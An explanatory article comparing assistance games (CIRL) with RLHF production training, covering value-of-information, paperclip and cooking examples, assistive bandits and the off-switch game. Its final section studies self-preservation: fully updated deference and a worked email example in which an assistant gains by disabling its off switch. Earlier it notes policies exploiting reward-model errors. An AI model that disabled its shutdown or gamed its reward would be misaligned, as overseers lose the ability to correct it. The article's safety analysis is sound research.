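# Why AI assistants are not trained to stay uncertain about what people want: assistance games and production training

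## Two ways to train an assistant

An AI assistant is a computer program that carries out requests made in ordinary language. Most current assistants, including ChatGPT and Claude, run on large language models, which are neural networks that generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training such a network to be an assistant requires a measure of success. Developers of production models, the ones released to the public, mostly use scores that a computer can calculate for each response. Since 2016, researchers, many of them at the University of California, Berkeley, have proposed instead measuring how well the assistant serves a goal that the user knows and the assistant does not.

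Suppose a user uploads a long document and types "clean up this report" without saying who will read it. If the readers are company directors, a good edit moves the conclusions to the front and cuts most of the test data. If they are engineers who have to repeat the tests, that edit removes the data they need. The assistant can guess who the readers are and edit for them, ask the user, or fix only the spelling and see what the user does next. Its training rewards determine which of these it learns to do.

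### The production pipeline

Developers first pretrain a network to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model does little besides continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example from a pretrained Meta model. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties. Given "clean up this report", a pretrained model might write the next line of an email containing that request instead of editing the report.

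Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The developer continues the same prediction training on examples of requests paired with good responses. The recipe OpenAI published in 2022 for InstructGPT used about 10,000 examples, and Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used around a million. The model now edits the report in roughly the way the edits in its examples suggest.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The network, now called the policy because it is the rule that picks actions, generates responses, and each response receives a score. Training then adjusts the network to make high-scoring responses more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores are derived from human judgements. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides the method into collecting feedback, fitting a reward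 model and optimising the policy. People typically compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The reward model, a second network, is trained to score responses so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people prefer one response to the other. In the standard version, a gap of zero predicts an even split, and a gap of two points predicts that people will pick the higher-scoring response about 88% of the time.

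This score is a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that the developer optimises in place of what people want. Casper and colleagues point out that a reward model learns from human approval, which can differ from what is good for the human, and that a policy can exploit the difference. A rater may well give a high score to a crisp, confident edit of the report without knowing who was going to read it. For mathematics and code, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic check, such as a known answer or a unit test. These checks are also proxies, though harder to exploit, and developers have no equivalent check for whether a report is well edited.

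With small variations, the objective of the RLHF stage is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\ y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here x is a prompt from the developer's collection D, y is a response that the policy π generates, and r(x, y) is the proxy reward for that response. 𝔼 means an average over prompts and responses. π_ref is the starting model, usually the fine-tuned model from the previous stage, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved away from it. The number β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, explains that the penalty is used because a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The penalty is imprecise, because it discourages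 any movement away from the starting model, whether or not the reward model is wrong there.

In this setup, Lambert explains, an episode normally consists of one prompt and one response, and the response has no effect on which prompt comes next. If the policy replies "Who will read it?", the reward model scores that question as a finished piece of work. The formula doesn't include the better edit that the answer would have made possible. If raters like well-placed questions, the reward model will score them highly and the policy will learn to ask some, but it will get no signal from what those questions lead to. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that training for highly rated single responses discourages clarifying questions and hedging. Whether it does depends on the raters and on the setup staying single-turn, which Lambert treats as the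 usual case but not the only one.

### A goal the assistant cannot see

The case for doing something else comes mainly from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) describes a "standard model" of AI in which people specify an objective and the machine optimises it. This works for chess, but he argues that outside puzzles and games, people can rarely write down what they want completely and correctly, and a more capable machine pursues the faulty objective more effectively. The usual illustration is King Midas, who got exactly the golden touch he asked for. A modern example is a social media algorithm that selects posts to maximise clicks. Russell argues that it will learn to make users more predictable instead of serving them better.

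Russell's alternative rests on three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. The principles come from a 2019 book, and Russell restates them in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*.

Russell accepts that a designer who is unsure which of several objectives is right can weight each by its probability and optimise the average, which is a fixed objective, if nothing more can be learned about the true one. When more evidence can arrive, he says, this approach fails because the machine can do better by getting the evidence first. For example, an assistant that averages over directors and engineers as possible readers will produce a compromise edit or bet on the likelier reader, while one that asks a five-word question can produce the right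 edit. The same argument suggests why production training can get by without hidden goals. If an episode ends with the first response, no further evidence will arrive, so the policy could use only an average score (a reward model that pools many people's comparisons is at best a rough version of that average). The case for a hidden goal depends mainly on conversations that continue past the first response.

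Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into a formal model, which researchers now call an assistance game. A human and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward. The reward depends on goal parameters, written θ, that only the human knows. In the report example θ says who the readers are and what they need. In the notation of Laidlaw and colleagues, the two players together try to maximise their joint expected return:

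$$J(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1}\,R(s_t,\,a^H_t,\,a^R_t;\,\theta)\right].$$

The state s_t is the situation at step t, here the document and the conversation so far. The human's action is a^H_t and the assistant's is a^R_t (R for "robot"). R(…; θ) is the reward they share at that step, T is the last step, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The average is over possible goals, starting states, and both players' actions. The human's policy π_H takes θ as an input, while the assistant's policy π_R takes only the history of states and actions.

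The assistance game differs structurally from the production objective because its reward depends on θ, which the assistant never sees. The proxy reward r(x, y) gives the same edit of the same report the same score whoever sent it. In the assistance game, that edit earns a high reward with one user and a low one with another, and the assistant must act before it knows which user it has. The game's many steps and second player matter less. Chess has both, but its rules specify what counts as winning, so a chess program doesn't need to learn it.

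What the assistant has in place of θ is a belief, a probability distribution over the possible goals. Some made-up numbers show how a belief gives value to asking and waiting. Say the right edit is worth 10, the wrong one nothing, and a question costs the user 1 in time and annoyance. The assistant's belief is 60% directors, 40% engineers. Editing at once for the directors is worth 6 on average. Asking first is worth 9, if the user answers truthfully. Now suppose that the assistant fixes the spelling, which suits either reader, and meanwhile the user deletes a table of test settings. People who write for directors do that 80% of the time, let us say, and people who write for engineers 10% of the time. Bayes' rule then moves the belief in directors from 60% to about 92%:

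$$\frac{0.6\times0.8}{0.6\times0.8+0.4\times0.1}\approx0.92.$$

Editing for the directors is now worth 9.2, slightly more than asking, so asking is no longer worth the user's time. Nobody had to add a rule about when to ask, because the threshold (90%, with these numbers) follows from the rewards and the penalty for asking.

The figures of 80% and 10% came from a human model, an assumed or learned rule for how a person with a given goal behaves. An assistance game requires such a model, while RLHF in its usual form does not. The model is also the obvious weak point. If people writing for engineers in fact delete tables just as often, the deletion carries no information, and the assistant has no basis for its 92% confidence.

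With the human model fixed, the user becomes part of the assistant's environment, and the game reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem of acting over time when part of the state, in this case θ, is hidden. Exact solutions cannot be computed for anything like an open conversation, so *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) approximates one. Its method prompts a language model to list possible intents, simulates the user's answers, and compares the estimated value of asking with that of acting. It also accounts for corrections, since editing first may be as good as asking if the user can easily reply "no, it's for the engineers". The method runs when the assistant is in use and does not change how the underlying model is trained.

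*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that assistance games assume a human utility function for the machine to estimate, and that no such function exists if some human values are truly incommensurable. The objection has little force when the user wants a report edited, since the user very likely knows who the readers are. It has more force when the user asks for advice on a career or a medical treatment. Russell himself lists irrational behaviour, changing preferences and conflicts between people as open problems.

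Another doubt is whether the criticism of fixed objectives applies to language models. In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) said that they imitate people rather than optimise a fixed objective, and he thought that worse, because they may pick up human goals as their own. His description fits pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, but it fits reinforcement learning badly, and that stage has grown. Lambert reports that training DeepSeek's R1, an early reasoning model, used only about 5% of its total computing power after pretraining, and that reinforcement learning now takes an increasing share in frontier models.

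### Three things called uncertainty

An assistant's developers may say that it "handles uncertainty" and mean any of three things. Only one of them is a belief over θ.

Uncertainty about the user's goal comes from the request. In their position paper *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) call this underspecification and stress that more training data cannot remove it, because the user has the missing facts. For example, a model asked to edit a report may not know who will read it, however much the model has learned about editing. Underspecification is also common. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in a well-known set of Google queries are ambiguous.

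Uncertainty in a reward model's estimate is uncertainty about the score. Suppose a developer trains five reward models on the same comparisons from different random starts, and their scores for one edit range from 2 to 9. The comparisons evidently don't determine how raters would judge such an edit, and collecting more of them should narrow the range. But all five models could give the edit a 9 because they have learned what raters usually like, even though the reader is still unknown. Agreement between reward models is therefore not evidence about θ for this user. It may not be strong evidence about the score either, since Casper and colleagues warn that the usual ways of estimating a network's confidence can be unreliable.

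Doubt expressed in words is a property of a model's output. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) distinguishes hedges such as "might", refusals to answer and numerical confidence scores, and takes it as well established that language models tend to be overconfident. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) adds that such wording can either report an estimate made by a separate method or be the only estimate there is. An assistant that says "I'm not sure who this is for, but here is a cleaned-up version" expresses doubt but acts exactly as a confident model would. An assistant with a well-formed belief might ask "Directors or engineers?" without hedging at all.

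Mixing these up causes practical problems. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, notes that an agent may report low confidence because a shop has many similar shirts or because the user never gave a size, and only the missing size calls for a question. Matsnev prompted five language models to report these two kinds of uncertainty separately, on tasks half of which lacked necessary details. On simulated household tasks, a combined measure of missed and needless questions improved by 73% on average over a method that used one confidence number. Since the models' weights did not change, the result shows that prompting can make stated uncertainty more useful, but not that training gave the models sound beliefs about users' goals.

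### What the public record can settle

No published recipe for a frontier model uses an assistance game as its main training objective. The recipes that Lambert describes, from InstructGPT to the models of 2026, rely on example responses, reward models, automatic checks and, lately, merging several specialist models into one. Research on assistance games has continued. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated version of the game. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trained a small open model to ask questions roughly in proportion to the value of the answers. In the 2024 talk, Russell said that replacing ChatGPT with a system that solves assistance games was "still some distance away."

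Laidlaw and colleagues say the proposal has not reached production after ten years because it is hard to make decisions under uncertainty about goals and because the method needs an accurate model of human behavior. Besides these engineering reasons, there may be commercial ones, since proxy rewards take little computation and have produced assistants that people pay for.

Any answer has to rest on incomplete evidence, because laboratories do not disclose their full training objectives. Lambert notes that the developers of the most complex recent models have not released full details of their training. A laboratory could already be rewarding its models for the outcome of whole conversations with simulated users whose goals are hidden, and outsiders would have no direct way to tell. They could not settle the question by observing the finished assistant, because a model that asks who a report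 is for may have learned to do so in an assistance game or from a few thousand good examples, or may be following a line in its instructions.

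## The 2016 proposal and the cost of solving it exactly

Researchers were inferring what people want from their behaviour well before 2016. Inverse reinforcement learning, which dates from around 2000, works out which reward function a person's behaviour would maximise, assuming that the person is acting well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two faults in using this method to build a helpful robot. The first is that a robot that observes people in the morning might learn to get coffee for itself, which is easy to fix by having it maximise the person's reward instead of adopting it as its own. The second, which is harder to fix, is that the method assumes people behave as if no robot were there. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee will stop to show it where the spare supplies are, or what to do if the pot has been on the hotplate too long. That is an inefficient way to make coffee,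 so a program that assumes efficiency will infer the wrong reward.

Their replacement, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is the original form of the assistance game.

### Who knows what

A CIRL game has these ingredients:

$$M=\langle S,\ \{A^H,A^R\},\ P,\ \{\Theta,R\},\ P_0,\ \gamma\rangle.$$

S, A^H and A^R are the sets of states, human actions and robot actions, and Θ is the set of possible goals. R is the shared reward and γ is the discount, as before. P gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions. At the start of the game, a random draw from P_0 sets the state and the goal.

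Only the human sees θ, but the robot knows P_0 and therefore how likely each goal was at the start. Both players then see the state and each other's actions. Both also receive the reward, but the robot's policy doesn't take it as an input, so the robot cannot use the reward to work out the goal.

The human and the robot receive the same reward at every step. If the human makes her goal clearer early on, or the robot works it out, the robot does better later and both benefit. The designer therefore doesn't have to add a bonus for teaching or for asking questions.

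Alan Fern and colleagues had already published a model, the hidden-goal Markov decision process, in which an assistant helps a person whose goal it cannot see. They treat the person as part of the environment, behaving according to a fixed rule. In CIRL, the person is a second player who can act differently because the robot is watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard this as the crucial difference, since a person who follows a fixed rule has no reason to teach the robot.

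### Paperclips and staples

Their smallest example has two moves. The human first makes two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. The goal θ is a number between 0 and 1, and p paperclips plus q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q. At θ = 0 only staples have value, and at θ = 1 only paperclips do.

The robot starts with a uniform belief over θ. Suppose that the human makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/3, one of each when it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips when it is higher. She makes two staples. The robot can now rule out every value from 1/3 upwards, so its belief is uniform between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. The reward is linear in θ, which means that the expected value of each option is its value at that mean:

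$$\text{90 staples: }\tfrac{5}{6}\times 90=75,\qquad \text{50 of each: }50,\qquad \text{90 paperclips: }\tfrac{1}{6}\times 90=15.$$

The robot makes 90 staples. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that once the robot can learn nothing more, it should act as though the mean of its belief were the true goal. Russell likewise concedes that averaging over objectives is good enough when no further evidence will arrive.

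The cut-offs at 1/3 and 2/3 are only an illustration, and finding the human's best choice takes another calculation. If she ignores the robot, she will make two staples for any θ below 1/2, because two staples are worth 2(1 − θ) and one of each is worth only 1. A robot that expects this will respond to two staples by making 90 more. It will respond to one of each by making 50 of each, because a person acting alone would make one of each only when θ is exactly 1/2.

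When θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and the robot's 90 staples are worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. One of each is worth only 1, but the robot then makes 50 of each, which brings the total to 51. She gives up 0.02 on her own move and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ) and making one of each leads to 51, so one of each is better once θ passes 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, it stays better up to 51/92, or about 0.554. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give this same range for the optimal pair of policies, and it proves their point that the best demonstration in isolation is not always the best way to teach, even when the robot expects that demonstration.

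The same effect appeared in a simulated navigation task. A simulated person steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the time, and the robot then had to collect rewards without her. When she demonstrated efficiently, she went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was and little else. When she chose her route to be informative, she visited the other good areas too, and across 500 random reward functions the robot did better after this kind of demonstration. The results also depended on how competent the robot assumed she was. It learned nothing from her if it assumed she acted at random, but if it assumed she acted perfectly, too many possible goals would have led her to take the same route. The simulated person also knew how the robot would learn from her, which few real users do.

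The result makes it harder to build a human model. Data on how people edit documents when they work alone may not describe how they edit once they know an assistant is drawing conclusions from each deletion.

### One coordinator and trillions of options

Finding the best pair of policies is easier in CIRL than in the general problem, where each player has private information and known exact methods take time that grows doubly exponentially. In CIRL, the only private information is θ, which the human learns once, at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a POMDP with a single decision-maker.

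The game can be reduced to a POMDP with a single decision-maker, a coordinator who sees only what both players see and so doesn't know the human's goal, θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a list of actions, one for each possible goal. The human takes the action listed for her goal, and the coordinator uses it to update its belief about which goal she has. Each hidden state of the POMDP combines a world state and a goal, so there are |S| × |Θ| hidden states. The coordinator's best policy gives the best pair of policies for the original game, so the robot can act optimally knowing only the current world state and its current belief about the goal, without the history that led to that belief.

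The price is the number of possible instruction sheets. A sheet names one of |A^H| actions for each of |Θ| goals, and the coordinator also has to choose the robot's action, so the number of options at each step is

$$|A^H|^{|\Theta|}\times|A^R|.$$

With 4 human actions, 3 goals and 5 robot actions, there are 4³ × 5 = 320 options. With 20 goals there are 4²⁰ × 5, or about 5.5 × 10¹², and each further goal multiplies the number by four. A planner has to evaluate these options at every step and for many beliefs.

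The coordinator is also fictional. The solution is the best two players could do if they agreed on all the instruction sheets in advance, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that nobody can program real people to follow such sheets.

### Removing the instruction sheets

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid almost all of this enumeration. Exact planners work backwards from the last step, so when the algorithm evaluates a plan for the robot, it already has the robot's response to each possible human action. The human knows her goal, so for each goal the algorithm can calculate the value of each of her actions and keep the best one. It doesn't have to try every instruction sheet, because a sensible person would follow only one of them. The number of options falls to |A^R|,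 from 5.5 trillion to 5 in the example, and the resulting policy is still optimal.

They tested the method on a cooking game in which a human and a robot add ingredients one at a time and only the human knows the recipe. With two ingredients, the time needed to find the robot's best policy was as follows:

| Possible recipes | Standard exact method | Malik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
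| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

An approximate version of the method handled larger kitchens. In a kitchen with four recipes and four ingredients, where making the right dish earns 1, it scored 0.63 on average, compared with 0.43 for the standard approximate planner.

Adding ingredients slowed both exact methods far more than adding recipes did. Ingredients determine how many actions each player has, and the new method's formula still includes the number of robot actions. The robot has only a few actions in the kitchen, but a chat assistant that writes a 100-token reply from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible replies. Even a method whose computation depended only on |A^R| could not list them all. Malik and colleagues wrote that they were still far from dealing with the high-dimensional real world.

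The solutions show how much can depend on how the human is modeled. In one game, the human wants either a sandwich (one meat, two bread) or a soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes). The robot starts with the meat, which both dishes need. A human who wants soup prepares tomatoes, which only the soup needs. A human who wants a sandwich does nothing. This wastes a turn, but the robot can infer that she wants a sandwich, since she would have prepared tomatoes if she wanted soup. In larger versions of the game, pairs that signalled this way made the right dish every time. When the human instead acted as if she were alone, and the robot expected that, the pair failed up to half the time.

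Inactivity works as a message only if the person means it as one. When simulated people taught this way, the pairs succeeded more than 90% of the time, even if the person's choices were somewhat random. When the people acted as if they were alone, success fell to about 70%, and to about 40% if their choices were also random. The evidence on whether real people teach robots this way was a pilot study that Malik and colleagues called encouraging but very preliminary.

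Their method does drop the assumption that people are perfectly rational. A common alternative, Boltzmann rationality, makes better actions more likely without making them certain:

$$\Pr(a^H)\ \propto\ \exp\big(\beta\,Q(a^H)\big).$$

Q(a^H) is the value of the action given how the robot will respond, and a larger β means the person chooses more reliably. The person can also follow other rules, as long as their choice depends on these values. This still excludes much ordinary behaviour, such as when a user overlooks an option or misjudges what the assistant will do next.

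In the online discussion *Is CIRL a promising agenda*, one supporter of the approach names the same two obstacles, the human model and the amount of computation inference needs in larger and longer-running environments. A critic quoted there objects that specifying a procedure that converges on the right goal just restates the problem of specifying the right goal. This objection seems too strong for narrow tasks, since a crude human model is enough to tell whether someone wants a sandwich or soup. It is more convincing for open-ended tasks, because nobody knows what a good enough human model would contain.

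### Learning the goal first

A developer can avoid joint planning by splitting the work between a reward model, which learns from a user's feedback what to achieve, and an agent, which learns how to achieve it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes this design, and RLHF for language models has the same structure.

Rohin Shah and colleagues compared this design with assistance in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), and Shah explained the argument on the podcast TalkRL. In his main example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice while she is at work and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry, which all use the same crust. An assistant that learns and acts within a single plan will make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask her about the filling and finish the pie. A system with one part for asking questions and another for baking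 cannot form this plan, because the baking starts only after the questions are over.

The separation also makes it harder to choose good questions. A component whose only job is to learn Alice's preferences might ask where she would hide if aliens landed from Mars, even though her answer won't affect dinner. A joint planner asks only when the answer could change what it does. It can also learn during a task and act on what it learns. If it sees someone gathering ingredients for a pie, for instance, it can fetch the mixing bowl. A reward learner could use that observation only the next time someone baked.

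These advantages depend on mixing communication with action. If all the communication happens before any action, assistance is equivalent to reward learning. RLHF in its usual form works this way, because the raters finish comparing responses before the policy serves any users.

Shah was careful about how much this shows. The paper compares optimal agents and doesn't consider how to compute them, so it gives reasons to want an assistance game solved but doesn't make one easier to solve. He also distinguishes what a system does from how developers train it, and says that human feedback could train a system that behaves like an assistant in his sense. For example, raters who judged whole conversations could reward the equivalent of making the crust first. The argument is therefore more against collecting all the feedback before acting than against human feedback in general. But such feedback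 would shape only the network's behaviour, and a network may learn to ask the right question in the situations it was trained on without maintaining anything like a belief about goals.

### People who are still finding out

CIRL assumes that the human knows θ, but *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies people who are still learning what they like, such as someone who keeps rearranging her desk because she can tell whether a layout suits her only by working at it. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines, or "arms", whose average payouts the player doesn't know. In each round of the paper's version, the human suggests an arm, the robot pulls that arm or a different one, and the human sees the payout. The robot sees the suggestions but not the payouts.

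If the human already knew which arm was best and suggested it more often than any other, the robot could pull the arm she had suggested most often so far, and its total expected loss would stay finite however long the game went on. Chan and colleagues prove that this strategy can fail for ever when the human is still learning. In their counterexample, the payout of one arm is known and the payout of the other is not, and the human always suggests the arm that looks better given the results so far. If the unknown arm is better but gives low payouts at first, she suggests the known arm and the robot pulls it. Neither of them then learns anything more about the unknown arm, so she keeps suggesting the worse one.

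A robot that accounts for her learning can avoid this by pulling neglected arms on her behalf, less and less often as time passes. If she suggests the arm with the best record more often than any other, these pulls are enough to bring the average loss per round to zero in the long run.

The robot now needs a belief about the human's beliefs as well as about the payouts, because each suggestion depends on what she currently believes about the arms. Chan and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network by reinforcement learning, with simple programs playing the human. They relied on the network's memory to carry the information it needed, rather than computing these beliefs explicitly.

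Some people who choose badly turned out to be easy to help. A person who repeats a choice after a win and switches after a loss does poorly alone because she keeps abandoning good arms. But each arm she suggests reveals whether the last pull paid, so a robot can in theory do as well as if it saw the payouts itself. In games of 50 rounds with four arms, a trained robot helping such a person lost an average of 3.5 compared with always pulling the best arm, while the best unassisted strategy lost 3.2.

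The experiments also measured the effect of giving the robot a wrong human model. One program usually suggested the arm with the best record and occasionally suggested one at random. A robot trained with the correct model of this program raised its total reward by 2.1 over the 50 rounds. A robot trained to expect someone who already knew the best arm lowered it by 4.0, and a robot trained for a different kind of learner lowered it by 2.2. For four of the five kinds of learner, a robot that ignored learning was worse than no robot. These results come from toy programs, so they are a poor guide to how large the harm would be with real people, but they show that a confident assistant with the wrong human model can be worse than no assistant.

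Lawrence Chan, the paper's first author, reviewed it in 2026 in *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*. He still thinks it obvious that people often discover their preferences by experience, and he regards the proof that an assistant that ignores this can fail forever as the main result. But he worries that the setting is too simplified to be interesting. He also says it isn't at all obvious how to turn the insight into a practical algorithm, a problem the paper avoided by training a network as a black box. He would now replace several of the theorems with one simple application to real human data. He thinks the result was new at the time but not that useful, because modelling human learning explicitly is hard.

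Other work on assistance games from these years also consisted largely of theorems and experiments on small games with simulated people. As late as 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues wrote that researchers had explored assistance games only in simple settings. Meanwhile, RLHF gave developers a procedure they could run on a large language model. It did not require a human to act alongside the model or an account of people's doubts about their own preferences, and by 2022 it had become the default.

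### Two special cases from July 2026

Work on exact and provable methods has continued, and two papers from July 2026 identify kinds of assistance game that a computer can solve efficiently.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues shorten the interaction. In each round, the human sees a goal and takes one action, and the assistant responds with one action. The goal may change between rounds. The assistant's policy therefore assigns one response to each human action, and the human chooses the action whose response suits her current goal. Adding a good response helps less when the policy already contains other good ones, and existing optimisation methods can use these diminishing returns to avoid searching every possible policy. Running time grows only polynomially with the numbers of goals, actions and rounds.

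The guarantee is that, over many rounds, the average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problem, are the same, which most experts doubt.

Chat assistants don't fit these conditions well. The assistant in the model sees the true reward after every round, while most users leave no score, and a thumbs-up is only a proxy for that reward. The human must follow a particular learning algorithm, and the sequence of goals must be fixed before play begins, although real users change their minds in response to what an assistant writes. Even a polynomial-time algorithm is of little use when the actions are all the replies a language model could produce. The most serious mismatch is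 that each exchange is separate, so an assistant that asks a question never gets to use the answer, as in single-turn RLHF. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave long interactions under one fixed goal for future work.

Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, allow a long game but require the human's next action to reveal her goal completely. In their example a human and a robot are building with blocks and have two left to place, one each. One possible shape needs both blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. Say the robot gives the first shape a probability of 20%, and the human, who does want it, puts her block at the side. A robot that expects people to act as if they were alone reasons that someone who wanted the second shape would also have started at the side half the time. Its belief in the first shape rises only to

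$$\frac{0.2\times1}{0.2\times1+0.8\times0.5}=\frac{1}{3},$$

so it puts its own block on top and builds the wrong thing. If she had started on top, that would have ruled out her shape altogether. Nothing she can do will get this robot to build what she wants.

A robot does better if it expects her to think ahead. It can reason that someone who wanted the second shape would start on top, because that removes all doubt, so a block at the side must mean the first shape. Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning gives an optimal solution whenever each goal has its own signalling action and the human loses nothing by using it. The computation then grows with |Θ| × |A^H| × |A^R|, the number of goals times the numbers of human and robot actions. Twenty goals need at least 20 human actions to signal them, so with 5 robot actions there are at least 2,000 combinations. Outside this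 class of games, they still consider planning over beliefs intractable while a robot is running, even after the earlier exponential reductions in computation.

Language meets part of the requirement unusually well, because a user can type far more than 20 different things and adding "for the engineers" takes almost no effort. But the method also needs a complete list of possible goals, which nobody has for open-ended requests. It assumes a person who anticipates how a naive robot would interpret her and who is almost perfectly rational, because the clearer signal may be only slightly better. Most users don't write that way. Someone preparing a report for directors and someone preparing one for engineers may both type "clean up this report". Lazarski and Fisac leave cases like this, where one action serves two goals, to future work.

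## The off-switch game and the limits of deference

Even small assistance games take a lot of computation to solve, so a laboratory would need a good reason to train an assistant this way. The main reason proponents give is safety. They argue that a machine unsure of what people want should let them correct it or switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns this argument into a game simple enough to solve by hand.

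A robot can have a reason to disable its off switch even if it has no survival instinct. If its fixed goal is to fetch coffee, it can't do that once somebody has switched it off. Almost any other fixed goal would give it the same reason.

### Why an uncertain assistant waits

Suppose an assistant has finished editing a report and could now email it to the whole company. Let U be the value to the user of sending the email. The user knows U, while the assistant has only a belief about it. The assistant can send the email immediately, which is worth U but gives the user no chance to stop it. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait for the user to approve the email or switch the assistant off.

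A rational user approves when U is positive and presses the switch when it is negative. The three options are therefore worth

$$\text{act: }\mathbb{E}[U],\qquad \text{switch off: }0,\qquad \text{wait: }\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)].$$

Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so waiting never does worse than the other two options. It does strictly better if the assistant thinks U could be either positive or negative. By the same reasoning, free information can't hurt someone who can ignore it.

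Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the user blocks the email whenever it would do harm.

The result depends on the user's decision being informative about U. If lightning switched the assistant off at random, waiting would only risk losing a plan worth 4 on average, so the assistant would do better to act at once. The result also depends on the assistant being uncertain about U. An assistant that is certain U is +10 gains nothing from waiting, even with a perfectly rational user.

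### People who press the wrong button

If the user makes the wrong choice with probability ε, she blocks some good emails, which lowers the expected value of waiting by 6ε, and approves some bad ones, which lowers it by another 2ε. Waiting is then worth 6 − 8ε, which is more than the 4 that acting is worth as long as ε is below 0.25. The assistant should therefore defer even to someone who gets one decision in five wrong.

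Suppose the assistant then learns more about the company and becomes 95% sure that the email is a good idea. The user's error rate is still 5%. Acting is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 5 = 9.25, and waiting is worth about 9.01, so the assistant stops deferring, even though the user is far more reliable than she needed to be at the start. With these payoffs and a 5% error rate, the assistant stops deferring when its confidence passes about 90.5%.

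Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general version for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,\Pr(C).$$

π(U) is the probability that the human approves an action worth U, and π′(U) is how fast that probability rises as U rises. C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because people don't overrule it at random, which depends on how uncertain the robot is. The second is what it would lose if they did. The paper's example of a negative Δ is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has a fairly good estimate of what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

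### Fully updated deference

The best-known objection to the safety argument starts from the fact that assistants learn. *Problem of fully updated deference*, from AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a machine that believes that one of three utility functions is right and that people know which. No single outcome does well on all three. Given a choice between acting on an average of the three and letting people switch it off, the machine might choose to be switched off, because people would then pursue the right function, even if less skilfully.

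But the machine can also prevent the shutdown, watch people until it has learned which function is right, and then pursue that one itself. A machine that can foresee this has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

The email example shows that a small gain is enough to make the assistant disable its switch. When the assistant is only 60% sure and the user errs 5% of the time, waiting for her is worth 5.6. If the assistant could disable the switch, find out U by observation and then decide for itself, it would get 10 in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, or 6 on average. It will do this unless finding out U lowers that average by more than 0.4. In the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse, the human's decision is the only source of information about the objective. They note that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then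 choose.

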